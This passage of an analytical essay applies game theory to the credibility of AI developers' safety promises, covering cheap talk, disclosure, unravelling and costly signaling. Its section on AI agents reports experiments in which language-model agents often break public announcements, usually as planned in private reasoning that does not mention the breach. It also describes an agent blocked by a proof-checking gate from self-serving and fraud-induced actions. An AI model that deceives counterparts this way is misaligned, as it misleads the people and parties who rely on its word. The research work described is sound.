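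I think the best reply relies on third parties. *Rational Reasonableness* (Hadfield and Macedo, 2012) argues that shared reasons help scattered people agree on what counts as a violation, so that they can respond to it together. If developers have said publicly that a training limit exists to keep models within what developers can monitor, then employees, customers and rivals can recognize when a company violates the limit's purpose, even if it follows the wording. But they can do this only if they know what the company did.

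### What people do when lying is free

*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) tested whether promises change behavior between strangers who will never meet again. Player A could stay out, which gave each player $5, or trust player B. A trusted B could either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave A $12 five times out of six and nothing otherwise. An A who got nothing couldn't tell whether B had taken the $14 or rolled and been unlucky. Without messages, 56 percent of the As trusted and 44 percent of the Bs chose to roll. When B could first write to A, these figures rose to 74 and 67 percent. The messages helped both sides, though a third of the Bs still chose the $14.

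Charness and Dufwenberg attributed this to guilt: a promise raises A's expectations, and B dislikes letting A down. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, tested another explanation, that people dislike breaking their own word. After pairs had exchanged messages in a similar game, he secretly gave some of the deciding players a new partner. The new partner might have received the same promise from somebody else, and so might expect just as much. Players who had made a promise and kept their original partner cooperated about 73 percent of the time. Players whose new partner had received a promise from somebody else cooperated about 54 percent of the time, roughly as often as those whose new partner had received no promise. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and Expectations*, later found that expectations also matter when a person's own promise has raised them.

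People are also more honest about facts than the theory predicts. In *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2006), Cai and Wang showed a sender one of five numbers. The sender then sent a message to a receiver, whose choice determined what both earned. As their interests diverged, less information got through, as Crawford and Sobel predicted. But senders were more truthful, and receivers more trusting, than even the most informative equilibrium predicts. Conscience may not fully explain this, because Cai and Wang could account for much of the behavior by assuming that players think only a step or two ahead. A company with lawyers and strategists will probably think further ahead.

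Barrett and Dannenberg's *An Experimental Investigation into "Pledge and Review" in Climate Negotiations* (2016) reports the experiment that most resembles a safety accord. Groups could avert a shared loss if their members contributed enough. They chose a collective target, pledged individual amounts and then decided how much to contribute. In some groups the members also reviewed one another's behavior, which could embarrass those who gave too little, but nobody could impose a penalty. The review raised targets and pledges but had very little effect on contributions.

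In an earlier experiment by the same pair, *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), groups usually succeeded with nonbinding pledges when they knew exactly how much they had to contribute, because each member could see that falling short would cause the loss. When they knew only a range, cooperation collapsed. AI developers are in the second situation, because nobody knows how capable a model can become before it is too dangerous to control.

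### A model of reluctant liars

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) formally models how a dislike of lying affects communication. The sender is worse off the further its report is from the truth, which could be because of guilt, a fine or a damaged reputation.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example, whose ideal restriction is lower than the regulator's by b = 0.1, now has k(m − t)² added to its loss when its true risk is t and it reports m. With k = 1, misstating the risk by a given amount adds as much to its loss as a restriction that misses its ideal by the same amount.

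Lowering the report slightly brings a lighter restriction but makes the lie larger. In equilibrium these effects must balance, which means that the understatement, t − m, multiplied by the rate at which the report rises with the true risk, equals b/k. A developer with the greatest possible risk has nothing to gain from lying, because the regulator will identify it anyway. Working down from there gives

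t − m = (b/k) × (1 − e^(−k(1 − m)/b)).

The understatement therefore starts at zero and soon settles near b/k, or 0.1. A developer with a risk of 0.6 reports about 0.5. The regulator expects this, adds 0.1 and sets a restriction of 0.6. In this way, the regulator can infer the exact risk of every developer above about 0.14. Developers below that level all report zero, since they can't go lower, and the regulator sets a restriction of about 0.07 for them.

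This is far more informative than the two vague messages that cheap talk allowed, even though nearly all the reports are false. A dislike of lying can therefore inform the listener without making anyone sincere. A scrupulous developer is worse off for being honest, because if it truthfully reports 0.6, the regulator takes its risk to be about 0.7 and restricts it too tightly.

The result also depends on how much a developer dislikes lying relative to how much it values a lighter restriction. Halving k doubles the usual understatement to 0.2 and raises the level below which everyone reports zero to about 0.24. The temptation in Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment was $4. A developer may have billions of dollars at stake, and there is little reason to expect its executives' discomfort with lying to grow in proportion.

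### From people to organizations

These experiments mostly tested individuals who made a promise and then decided, minutes later, whether to keep it. *Teams Promise but Do Not Deliver* (Nielsen, Bhattacharya et al., 2019) compared individuals with teams of two in a similar trust game. Promises increased cooperation among individuals, as in the earlier experiments. Teams made promises about as often but consistently broke them. Pairs of students in a laboratory differ from companies, but if sharing a decision with one other person makes people this much less likely to keep a promise, sharing it with a board and several committees may make them even less likely to keep it.

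Staff turnover makes promises even less reliable. Vanberg's players felt bound by their own promises but hardly at all by promises that other people had made. A new chief executive who inherits a predecessor's safety pledge is in much the same position as a player whose partner received a promise from someone else. The people who gave the original reasons for the pledge may still believe them, but they no longer make the decisions.

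Organizations have some features that make it easier to hold them to their word. They keep written records, so outsiders can compare their stated reasons from year to year more easily than they could an individual's. They also employ people who may have joined because of a promise and may resign or speak out if the company drops it. Both help only if somebody notices the change and can penalize the company for it, and neither makes the company itself feel obliged to keep its word.

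### What AI agents do with their promises

Researchers can now run similar experiments on agents built from language models, which sometimes negotiate on behalf of people and companies. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six one-shot games. They told each model its own public announcement and those of the other players, then let it choose in private. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 percent of scenarios. In most of these cases, the models did not mention breaking a promise in their written reasoning.

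That figure probably overstates how readily the models break their word, because the experimenters assigned the announcements and the prompt told the models to maximize their own outcome. Vanberg's players also cared less about promises they hadn't made themselves. And some of the models' departures from their announcements harmed nobody.

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed the first of these problems. Groups of five agents played the same games for ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement after seeing any earlier ones, and then chose its action. The private plans let the researchers check whether an agent already planned to break its word when it made the announcement. They used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, which newer models have since surpassed.

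Each model broke its announcements much more often in some games than in others. When all five agents ran on the same model, GPT-5.2 did so 96.7 percent of the time in one game and 15.3 percent in another. Claude ranged from 0 to 61.9 percent and Llama from 10.2 to 98.6 percent. In the games where agents broke their announcements most often, more than 90 percent of the breaches were already in their private plans. These plans predicted what the agents did, though a written plan may not reflect the computation that produces an agent's choice.

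One of the games shows that an agent can break its announcement without doing harm. Five diners split a bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. The expensive dish adds 5 to a diner's own enjoyment but only 1.2 to their share of the bill, so everyone is tempted to order it. If all five do, each ends up with 2, but if all five order the cheap dish, each gets 3. Llama agents broke their announcements in 98.4 percent of cases, but they mostly announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so everybody did well. GPT-5.2 agents broke theirs almost as often, but they ordered the expensive dish and earned 2 each.

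In a group of one Claude agent and four GPT-5.2 agents, both models began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round they were truthfully announcing the expensive dish. Their ratings of one another's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to about 4 out of 5, but they cooperated no more than before and still earned exactly 2 each. A developer that openly says it will race if its rivals do would be sincere in the same way.

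Believing other agents' announcements could also lower an agent's earnings. A lone Llama agent that announced first among four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02 a round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. The gap lasted all ten rounds. Llama acted as though the Claude agents' announcements were commitments, but the Claude agents didn't treat them that way.

### Promises compared with contracts

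*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared promises with stronger arrangements. It tested five remedies on six models, using 1,535 scenarios about dangerous uses of AI, each with the structure of a simple game. Without any remedy, the models reached the outcome with the highest total welfare about 62 percent of the time. A mediator's recommendation raised this the most, by 31 percentage points, and contracts raised it the least, by 3.

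The contract results do not show that binding agreements hardly work, because the prompt told each model that the *other* party had bound itself, while the model remained free to do as it liked. A model told this has no reason to fear being exploited, but it can still gain by exploiting the other party. The effect was worst in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who is sure that the other will swerve should go straight. Because both models received that assurance, crashes rose from 6 percent to 38 percent with contracts and to 26 percent with promises. The mediator's success is also hard to interpret, because the mediator told each model what to do and the models may just have been following advice.

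*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts that changed the payoffs of everyone who signed. Six models, told to maximize their own points, played four games in which each player gains by exploiting the others. In some conditions, the models could propose and vote on contracts or mediators. The table shows how much of the gain from full cooperation the models achieved on average.

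| Arrangement | How it works | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | Players choose once | 7% |
| Reputation | Partners change, but players see past behavior | 23–32% |
| Repetition | The same players meet again | 59% |
| Mediation | Players may let a mediator with a published plan act for them | 70% |
| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 80% |

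The training-limit game shows why such a contract works. Suppose a developer that breaks the limit alone must pay the other 5. It then gets 10 − 5 = 5, less than the 6 it would get by keeping the limit. A developer that keeps the limit while the other breaks it gets 0 + 5 = 5, more than the 3 it would get by breaking it too. Each developer now does better by keeping the limit, whatever the other does and however either feels about safety. But in the experiment the software saw every action and made every payment automatically, while developers would need some way to discover the breach and collect the money. Tewolde and colleagues also had no condition in which the models only exchanged promises, so their results can't show how much better contracts are than promises alone.

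### Claims and reasons that others can check

A listener can partly check some messages, which puts them between free talk and an enforced contract. Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) built a game called MixTalk around such messages in *Verification Required*. A sender, such as a job applicant's agent, knows 12 or 24 facts, half of which the receiver can check. The receiver can make only a few checks before estimating all the facts. If the receiver catches a false claim about a checkable fact, the sender is penalized.

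For one pairing of models, the researchers varied how much the receiver could check. The sender invented and exaggerated far more when the receiver could check nothing. When the receiver could see the truth about anything the sender chose to mention, the sender largely stopped inventing things but left out more unfavorable information. The receiver's estimates were best with full checking and worst with none. Without checks, it also trusted true claims less, much as Berlin discounted the Russian warning in 1914.

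In the wider tournament, models that were good at persuading tended to be bad at judging claims, and vice versa. A regulator that chose an AI system to examine safety reports because the system wrote persuasive ones might therefore end up with a poor examiner.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) applied the same idea to reasons. An agent playing a trader proposed a trade to an agent playing a risk manager. In one condition the trader sent only the proposal. In the other it added a short explanation and specific claims that the risk manager could audit, for example that the trade was a hedge and that its risk was within the limit. Of the trades just within the limit, the manager approved at least 96 percent of those with claims and at most about 9 percent of those without. Across the main tests, fewer than 1 percent of approved trades broke the rules.

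Much of this apparently strong support for checked reasons follows from the experiment's design. The risk manager's rules required it to reject most borderline proposals that came without claims, and all the borderline trades in the comparison were in fact acceptable. Approval was just as high when the manager never audited anything. No trader sent an ordinary explanation without the specific claims, so the experiment can't separate the value of a checkable reason from the value of extra information.

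The results on deterrence are puzzling too. In Bańka and Chudziak's model, a trader gains V if a bad trade goes through and loses L if an audit catches it. Ignoring a small deduction for writing an explanation, the trader gains nothing on average by cheating if the chance of detection is at least V/(V + L). This threshold is one third when V = 1 and L = 2, and two thirds when V = 2 and L = 1, the setting meant to tempt the trader. The manager audited only 30 percent of proposals, so the chance of detection was below the threshold in both cases. Yet bad approvals stayed at 0.2 and 0.4 percent. The audits alone can't have made cheating unprofitable, so the trader must have held back for some other reason, perhaps because its training had made it fairly honest or because it didn't work out the odds.

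### Binding the action itself

A party negotiating with an AI agent, unlike one negotiating with a human, may be able to read the program that will make the decision. Tennenholtz introduced the idea of program equilibrium in 2004. Each player submits a program that can read the other program's code and then chooses the player's action. A pair of programs is in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

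In the training-limit game, both developers could submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, keep the limit. Otherwise, break it." If both submit it, they both keep the limit and each gets 6. A developer that submits anything else faces a program that breaks the limit, so it can get at most 3. Cooperation is now an equilibrium even though the developers play only once, because a developer can't change its program after the other has responded to it.

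This version is fragile, since one extra space in the code would stop two otherwise identical programs from cooperating. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots can cooperate even if their code differs. But proofs about arbitrary programs are often hard or impossible to find, and the decisions of a large neural network don't come in a form suited to proof.

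Language models may help by writing and reading simpler programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models to predict whether each of 239 strategies would always cooperate with a cooperative partner. The best model was right about 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent after the researchers scrambled all the names in the code. They then had agents write programs for repeated games, with each agent able to read its opponent's previous program. Agents told to deceive put feints in their code but didn't substantially outscore their opponents. A 12 percent error rate would still be worrying in a decision about a dangerous training run. The agents also read their opponent's previous program rather than its next one, which could behave differently.

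*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which the parties write their agreement in a formal language. For each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the agreement. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct. The agent has to find the proof, which may be difficult, but checking it is easy, so nobody has to understand or trust the agent.

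Their example is a travel agency's agent that arranges a family's trip. The contract caps spending at 2,000 euros, allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and lets the agent send the family's passport only to the consulate. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the booking fails because the agent can't prove that the hotel's rating is high enough. Later, the agent falls for a fraudulent email and tries to send the passport to a stranger, which also fails, although the Airlock detects neither the greed nor the fraud. Once the agent proves that it has booked every night and obtained the visa, the Airlock releases the agent's payment, and the family can't withhold it.

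Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the contract's conditions hold throughout, even if the agent is malicious. The guarantee depends on the proof checker, the Airlock's software, and the accuracy of the formal descriptions of what each tool does. If a hotel's rating is wrong, the agent can book a bad hotel even though its proof is valid. The parties must also have written down what they actually want. So far the method covers one agent working under one contract.

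Suppose a developer put such a gate in front of its computers, so that no training run could start without proof that it stayed within the agreed limit. Other developers would no longer need to know whether its executives believed in the limit, and a new chief executive couldn't quietly abandon it. But the gate would control only the computers behind it, so other developers would still need evidence that the developer had no more computers elsewhere.

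## When does the ability to show evidence force the truth out?

A proof that a training run stayed within an agreed limit is hard evidence, which is information that a party can withhold but cannot fake. A developer with hard evidence can't lie about what it covers, but can still stay silent. In 1981 two economists, Grossman and Milgrom, showed why staying silent may not help the developer.

### The unravelling argument

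Suppose a model's risk level is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, each equally likely, and the regulator sets a restriction equal to the risk it expects. Every developer has test results that prove its model's level and wants the lightest restriction possible. If developers could make claims but not show their results, they would all claim level 1 and the regulator would learn nothing.

The outcome is different when developers can show evidence. If they all stay silent, the regulator expects a risk of 3 and restricts them all accordingly. The developer at level 1 can do much better by showing its results. The silent developers are then those at levels 2 to 5, whose average risk is 3.5, so the developer at level 2 has even more reason than before to show its results. Once it does, the average rises to 4, and the developer at level 3 shows its results too. The average is then 4.5, so the developer at level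 4 does the same. Only the developer at level 5 is still silent, and the regulator can infer its level from that.

The regulator ends up knowing everything, although the developers at levels 4 and 5 would have liked it to know nothing. This result requires neither sincerity nor the partly shared interests that cheap talk depends on.

Grossman made the argument about sellers who know the quality of their goods. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) describes a "persuasion game" in which an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses which data to show a buyer or regulator. The firm may conceal data but can't misreport them. If communication is free and the regulator can detect any withholding, the regulator responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that any missing data are very unfavorable, so the firm does best to disclose everything.

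The argument has four premises: nobody can fake the evidence, showing it is free, everyone knows it exists, and the audience is skeptical of silence. Suppose the first is false, and a developer at level 5 can doctor its results to look like level 1. If doctoring them is as bad for the developer as two steps of restriction but spares it four, it will do so, and the regulator can no longer trust a result of 1.

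A less obvious premise is that the safest developer gains from showing that it is safer than the others. In the example it does, because the regulator can fine-tune the restriction, but many real decisions allow only a few options. Suppose that risk can be anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The regulator can only approve or refuse a release, and it approves whenever it expects a risk of 0.4 or less. Every developer with a risk below 0.8 could prove only that its risk is below 0.8. Their average risk is 0.4, so the regulator approves them all, including those between 0.4 and 0.8 that it would have refused had it known their risk. The safest developers could prove more, but they would gain nothing by it because they are already approved. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium here, if the regulator treats "below 0.8" as meaning 0.8. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022)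 shows more generally that when the receiver has only a limited number of actions, full disclosure is one equilibrium among others in which the sender withholds evidence.

Sometimes no developer wants the regulator to know everything about it. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases in which a party that learned everything about the other would demand the most the other would accept before walking away. If a developer proved exactly how much a safety rule would cost it, the regulator might demand as much as the developer could bear. Unravelling is then no longer assured, and in some equilibria the party with the evidence is worse off than if it could not show any.

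### Evidence that may not exist

Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), dropped the assumption that everyone knows the evidence exists. Companies don't always have the information investors want, and a company that lacks it usually can't prove that it does. A company with bad news can therefore stay silent, and investors can't tell it apart from a company that has nothing to disclose.

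Let risk again be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with a regulator that sets a restriction equal to the risk it expects. A developer has evidence of its risk with probability 3/4. Developers that have evidence will show it if the risk is below some cutoff c and hide it otherwise. At the cutoff, showing the evidence and hiding it must lead to the same restriction, so c must equal the average risk of all the silent developers:

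c = [¼ × ½ + ¾ × (1 − c) × (1 + c)/2] ÷ [¼ + ¾ × (1 − c)].

The first term in the numerator represents the developers without evidence, whose average risk is ½. The second represents those who have evidence but hide it, whose risks range from c to 1. The equation simplifies to 3c² − 8c + 4 = 0, and its only solution between 0 and 1 is c = 2/3.

Developers with evidence of a risk above 2/3 therefore hide it. Half of all developers are silent, and half of those are hiding evidence. The regulator gives every silent developer a restriction of 2/3, which is too strict for those that have no evidence (their average risk is 1/2) and too lax for those that are hiding it (5/6).

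Even a few developers without evidence make it possible for others to hide the risks a regulator would most want to know about. If a developer has evidence with probability p, those who have it can safely withhold it when their risk is above (1 − √(1 − p))/p. Even when p is 99 percent, this cutoff is only about 0.91, so developers can hide any risk above that level.

One remedy is to require testing, so that no developer can claim to have no results. The California and New York testing laws that Anthropic describes push p toward 1 for the tests they cover. Without such a rule, a developer does best to test in private. In the example, a developer that can choose whether to show its evidence faces an average restriction of 4/9, compared with 2/3 for one that never tested.

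Even when a test is required, a developer can still disclose selectively, showing true evidence while leaving out what would change the conclusion. Suppose that each test of a model measures its true risk with an error equally likely to be anywhere between −0.3 and +0.3. A developer that runs five tests and shows only the lowest result will understate the risk by 0.2 on average. With eleven tests, the average understatement is 0.25. The reported result is genuine, but a regulator can add back the average understatement only if it knows how many tests the developer ran.

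The developer may also choose its tests based on the results it expects. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the sender does not initially know the truth and privately decides which experiments to run, so it can mislead through both its choice of experiments and its choice of which results to reveal. Medical journals addressed a similar problem by refusing to publish clinical trials that researchers had not registered before starting them. A regulator could ask developers to list their tests in advance and then treat any missing result as a bad one.

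### Evidence that gives away secrets

Showing evidence usually has a downside for an AI company. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) studies a manager whose disclosure gives competitors useful information. Investors know that the manager has the information, but if the manager stays silent, they can't tell whether the news is bad or just not good enough to outweigh the harm of publishing it.

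In the running example, suppose every developer has evidence, and showing it harms the developer as much as an extra 0.1 of restriction. If developers hide every risk above c, the regulator gives the silent ones a restriction of (1 + c)/2. A developer at the cutoff does equally well either way, so c + 0.1 = (1 + c)/2, which gives c = 0.8. Developers with risks above 0.8 therefore stay silent and get a restriction of 0.9. If the harm from disclosure is 0.25, developers hide every risk above 0.5, and if it is 0.5 or more, no developer shows evidence.

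The regulator can still judge silence correctly on average if it knows what disclosure would cost the developer. In practice, only the developer knows what its secrets are worth, and it has a strong incentive to say they are valuable. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far this cost explains a silence, such as the redactions in METR's report.

A lab that publishes evidence of danger may also reveal its progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab whose tests may find a dangerous capability. The lab also knows whether it has reached a technical milestone that its rival could still match. If the lab publishes a warning, outside defenders can reduce the risk, for example by patching vulnerable software. The warning proves only that the danger is real, but because advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, the rival also learns that the lab is probably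 ahead and may speed up its own research.

In Ding's numerical example, 70 percent of labs with evidence of danger are advanced. The rival speeds up if it thinks the chance that the lab is advanced exceeds 60 percent, so it would speed up after every warning if publication were compulsory. When publication is voluntary, about 18 percent of advanced labs publish a warning, compared with 28 percent of the others, because advanced labs have a larger lead to lose. (Even with no rival to fear, only a third of either group would publish, because a verified warning is costly to prepare.) Since advanced labs publish less often, they make up exactly 60 percent of the labs that warn. The rival is then indifferent between speeding up and not, and speeds up after about 61 percent of warnings. If it always sped up, so many advanced labs would stop publishing that it would no longer gain by doing so.

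Rewarding labs for warning can backfire if the reward is too large. When Ding raises the lab's return from reporting from 4 to 7, a third of the advanced labs and half of the others publish. The rival then speeds up after every warning, and the warnings raise the chance of an accident instead of slightly lowering it. A confidential channel to the defenders works better. With the return at 4, and a channel that protects somewhat less well than a public warning, about a third of the advanced labs that report use it. The rival then speeds up after only 8 percent of public warnings, and accident risk falls by more than six times as much as without the channel. The size of these effects depends on the numbers Ding chose, but the reason for them is more general: a lab that can warn confidentially will stop warning publicly if the rival reacts too strongly.

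Ding also proves that if a lab's only reason to warn is to avoid an accident that would hurt it too, its voluntary warnings must make an accident less likely, because otherwise it wouldn't give them. The guarantee fails if the lab has something else to gain, such as publicity, or if the rival's haste mainly endangers outsiders. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". If that description was fair, Anthropic had publicity to gain and Ding's guarantee doesn't cover the announcement, even if every vulnerability was real.

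### Readers who trust silence too much

Unravelling also depends on what the receiver infers from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple game. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a receiver or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high. Lying was impossible, showing the number was free, and everyone knew that the sender had seen it. Under these conditions, theory predicts that senders will show every number except perhaps 1, and that receivers will respond to silence by guessing 1.

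Senders showed their high numbers but withheld low ones. Many receivers were not skeptical enough of silence, at least without repeated feedback on how they were doing. The senders weren't making a mistake by withholding. When the experimenters asked them what guesses they expected from receivers, their answers were accurate on average, and senders who expected more generous guesses withheld more.

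Mild credulity among receivers is enough to stop the unravelling. If receivers guess 2.5 when a sender stays silent, senders with a 1 or a 2 do better by hiding their number. Those senders average 1.5, so the receivers' guess is one point too high.

Professional regulators ought to be warier than people playing a laboratory game. But they get little feedback that would teach them to be suspicious, because they handle few cases and may never find out what a silent company was hiding. They could instead write the suspicion into their rules, for example by treating a required test as failed until the developer shows the result. Individual officials would then not have to think the worst of a company they deal with every week.

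### Warnings that rivals suspect

A regulator usually worries that a developer is understating risk, so it treats missing evidence as bad news. When a lab warns its rivals about a risk, they suspect instead that it is exaggerating to slow them down and withholding reassuring results.

This is the situation in *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, where selective disclosure backfires. A lab that picks its evidence to make the danger look as severe as possible can undermine trust in everything it shares. In the earlier example of five noisy tests, showing only the highest result overstates the risk by 0.2 on average. A rival that suspects this will subtract 0.2, even from the result reported by an honest lab whose evidence was representative.

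According to the model, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself, because the rival can use the warning to decide what to test and then trust its own results. Warnings are therefore probably least credible when other labs need them most. If only the leading lab's AI system is capable enough to show a dangerous behavior, the labs behind it have no system in which to test for that behavior. A lab close enough to check the evidence could also overtake the leader if the leader paused. The model's author proposes a simplified procedure for scoring early warnings, based on a published safety case about scheming (an AI system secretly pursuing aims of its own). If labs shared a procedure, each might have less freedom to select its most frightening results.

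The audience may not know whether a developer wants to look more or less advanced than it is. A leading lab might want to look less advanced to avoid regulation, while a trailing lab might want to look more advanced to attract investors. No skeptical interpretation of silence discourages both from staying silent. If outsiders assume a silent lab is trailing, the leading lab gains by staying silent, and if they assume it is leading, the trailing lab does. Hagenbach and colleagues proved that full disclosure is guaranteed when there are no such cycles of types wanting to pass for one another, so their guarantee does not apply here.

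Even a warning that everybody believes may not be enough, because each lab's high threshold for acting gives the other a reason to keep its own threshold high. The model's term for this is a hysteresis trap. Suppose, for example, that a lab would lose 10 in a disaster, which will happen with probability r unless both labs stop. A lab also loses 1 by stopping if the other stops too, and 5 by stopping alone. A lab that thinks the other will stop with probability p should stop only if 10rp is greater than p + 5(1 − p). If p is 90 percent, a risk of about 16 percent is enough. If p is 50 percent, the risk must exceed 60 percent. At 30 percent, the lab carries on even if disaster is otherwise certain, because it doubts that stopping would prevent it.

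Governments can reason in the same way. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause in September 2026 on the grounds that "the Chinese won't pause". This argument doesn't depend on doubting any lab's evidence of danger, so giving better evidence to Washington alone would not answer it.

### Showing evidence only if others do

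A developer might open its files if it were sure that its rivals would open theirs and wouldn't misuse what they saw. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) asked what parties could achieve if they could make such conditional offers binding.

In their example, two countries are dividing a territory, and the first doesn't know whether the second has a strong or weak army. Suppose the whole territory is worth 1, the second country would win a war with probability 0.8 if strong and 0.4 if weak, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. If the first country thinks strength is unlikely, it offers a share of 0.3, the least that a weak country would accept. A strong country expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from fighting, so it fights.

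The strong country could let inspectors in to prove its strength, which would raise the offer to 0.7. But the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defenses, which the first country would then attack. If the attack reduces the strong country's payoff by 0.2, to 0.5, it does better to keep the inspectors out and go to war, so being able to prove its strength doesn't help it.

A conditional offer solves the problem. The second country admits the inspectors only if the first has already bound itself to offer a strong country 0.8 and not to exploit the weak point. The second country then gets 0.8 instead of 0.7, and the first gets 0.2 instead of the 0.1 it could expect from war. A developer whose proof of compliance would expose its training methods is in a similar position to the second country.

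In an earlier version, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that none of this would be necessary if the inspectors could see the army's strength without seeing the weak point. The strong country would invite them, and the ordinary unravelling argument would then apply. This is a good reason to want tools such as confidential computing, which may let a developer prove one fact about a computation while hiding the others.

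The harder cases call for an extension of program equilibrium in which each party's program, or device, also determines what to disclose. If every device is of the agreed kind, they all disclose and carry out the agreed actions. If one party submits something else, the others share information among themselves, punish it and tell it nothing. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such devices can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each party at least what it could secure if the others combined against it. This includes every efficient outcome that meets that condition, meaning one where no party could do better without another doing worse. But many different bargains qualify, and the devices don't determine which one the parties should choose.

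Two programs that each wait to see whether the other will disclose could wait forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by having each program occasionally disclose and cooperate without checking. A shared random signal ensures that all the programs do this at the same moment. A cheat can exploit these moments, but if they occur 1 percent of the time, it can gain at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game.

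The devices rely on strong assumptions. They must disclose hard evidence, since a program that could report a false type would be worthless. Each party must show that the code it shares will actually make its decisions, and must share that code without revealing its private information before the other side has disclosed anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest a sealed environment in which copies of the parties' AI agents could inspect one another. The copies could send out only what the devices had agreed to disclose, and the environment would delete its contents if a copy tried to send anything more.

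They say that neither human institutions nor AI systems have this degree of transparency and binding power, and that neural networks trained by different developers may be unable to read one another's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also warns that revealing source code may be impractical. A rival cannot inspect a company's board the way it could read a program. Two developers could achieve part of the same result by giving their files to a third party that releases each set only when it holds both. But they would have to trust the third party, which the devices were meant to make unnecessary, and the exchange would not bind either company's conduct after the files were released.

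## When does bearing a cost make a safety commitment credible?

Hard evidence does not settle how a developer will behave in the future. A developer that wants others to trust its promises can give something up now, or arrange to lose something later if it breaks them. How much this should reassure others depends on what a developer that meant to cheat would have lost by taking the same step.

### Telling a restrained developer from an opportunist

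Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered employers who can't tell able applicants from less able ones. In his example, an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able worker is worth 1. Education makes neither of them more productive, but y units of it cost a less able worker y and an able worker only y/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. An able worker gets the education, because it raises their pay by 1 and costs them 0.75. A less able worker doesn't, because the same raise would cost them 1.5. Employers then find that the educated workers are the able ones.

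This works because every additional unit of education costs the less able worker more than the more able one. Economists call this condition single crossing. A curve through the combinations of pay and education that one type of worker likes equally well crosses any such curve for the other type only once.

Spence's workers all gain the same amount by passing for able, but developers bargaining over a training limit can gain different amounts from being trusted. Suppose that A in the two-developer game is one of two types. A restrained developer has the payoffs of the stag hunt, in which secretly winning the race is worth only 5, while an opportunist values it at 10. B has the restrained developer's payoffs and will keep the limit if it trusts A enough. Without that trust, both developers race and A gets 3 whatever its type. With it, a restrained A gets 6, a gain of 3, while an opportunist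 breaks the limit and gets 10, a gain of 7. The opportunist, the type B should avoid, therefore gains more than twice as much from B's trust.

Suppose A can take a costly step to win that trust. If the cost is the same for both types, taking the step gives B no reason to trust A more. Both types would accept a cost of up to 3, and neither would accept more than 7. Between 3 and 7, only an opportunist would find the step worthwhile, so B would have reason to trust A less. The step separates the types only if it costs a restrained developer at most 3 and an opportunist at least 7. Costing the opportunist twice as much is not enough. If the step costs the restrained developer 3 and the opportunist 6, the opportunist still gains 1.

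Few expenses fall that unevenly by themselves, but A can make the cost depend on what it does afterwards. Suppose A leaves a deposit of 5 with a third party, who returns it if A keeps the limit and otherwise gives it to B, and suppose that any breach would be detected. A restrained developer loses nothing. An opportunist that posts the deposit also does better by keeping the limit, just as it would under a contract that imposed the same payment. The deposit needs to exceed only 4, which is what an opportunist gains by cheating instead of keeping the limit, and not 7. B doesn't learn which type A is, but it doesn't need to, because an opportunist with no reason to cheat is also a good partner.

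### Four ways to pay

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2021) classifies such costs by when a party bears them and whether their size depends on its later conduct. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies this classification to AI and supplies the examples in the table.

| Mechanism | When the party pays | Does the amount depend on later conduct? | AI example |
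|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continued accounting for the chips in data centers |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it can recover some of the money | Investment in models whose workings people can follow |

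Reducible costs and tying hands change what a party will want to do later. A party bears sunk and installment costs whether or not it keeps its word, so these costs can only convey information, and only if an untrustworthy party would have refused to bear them.

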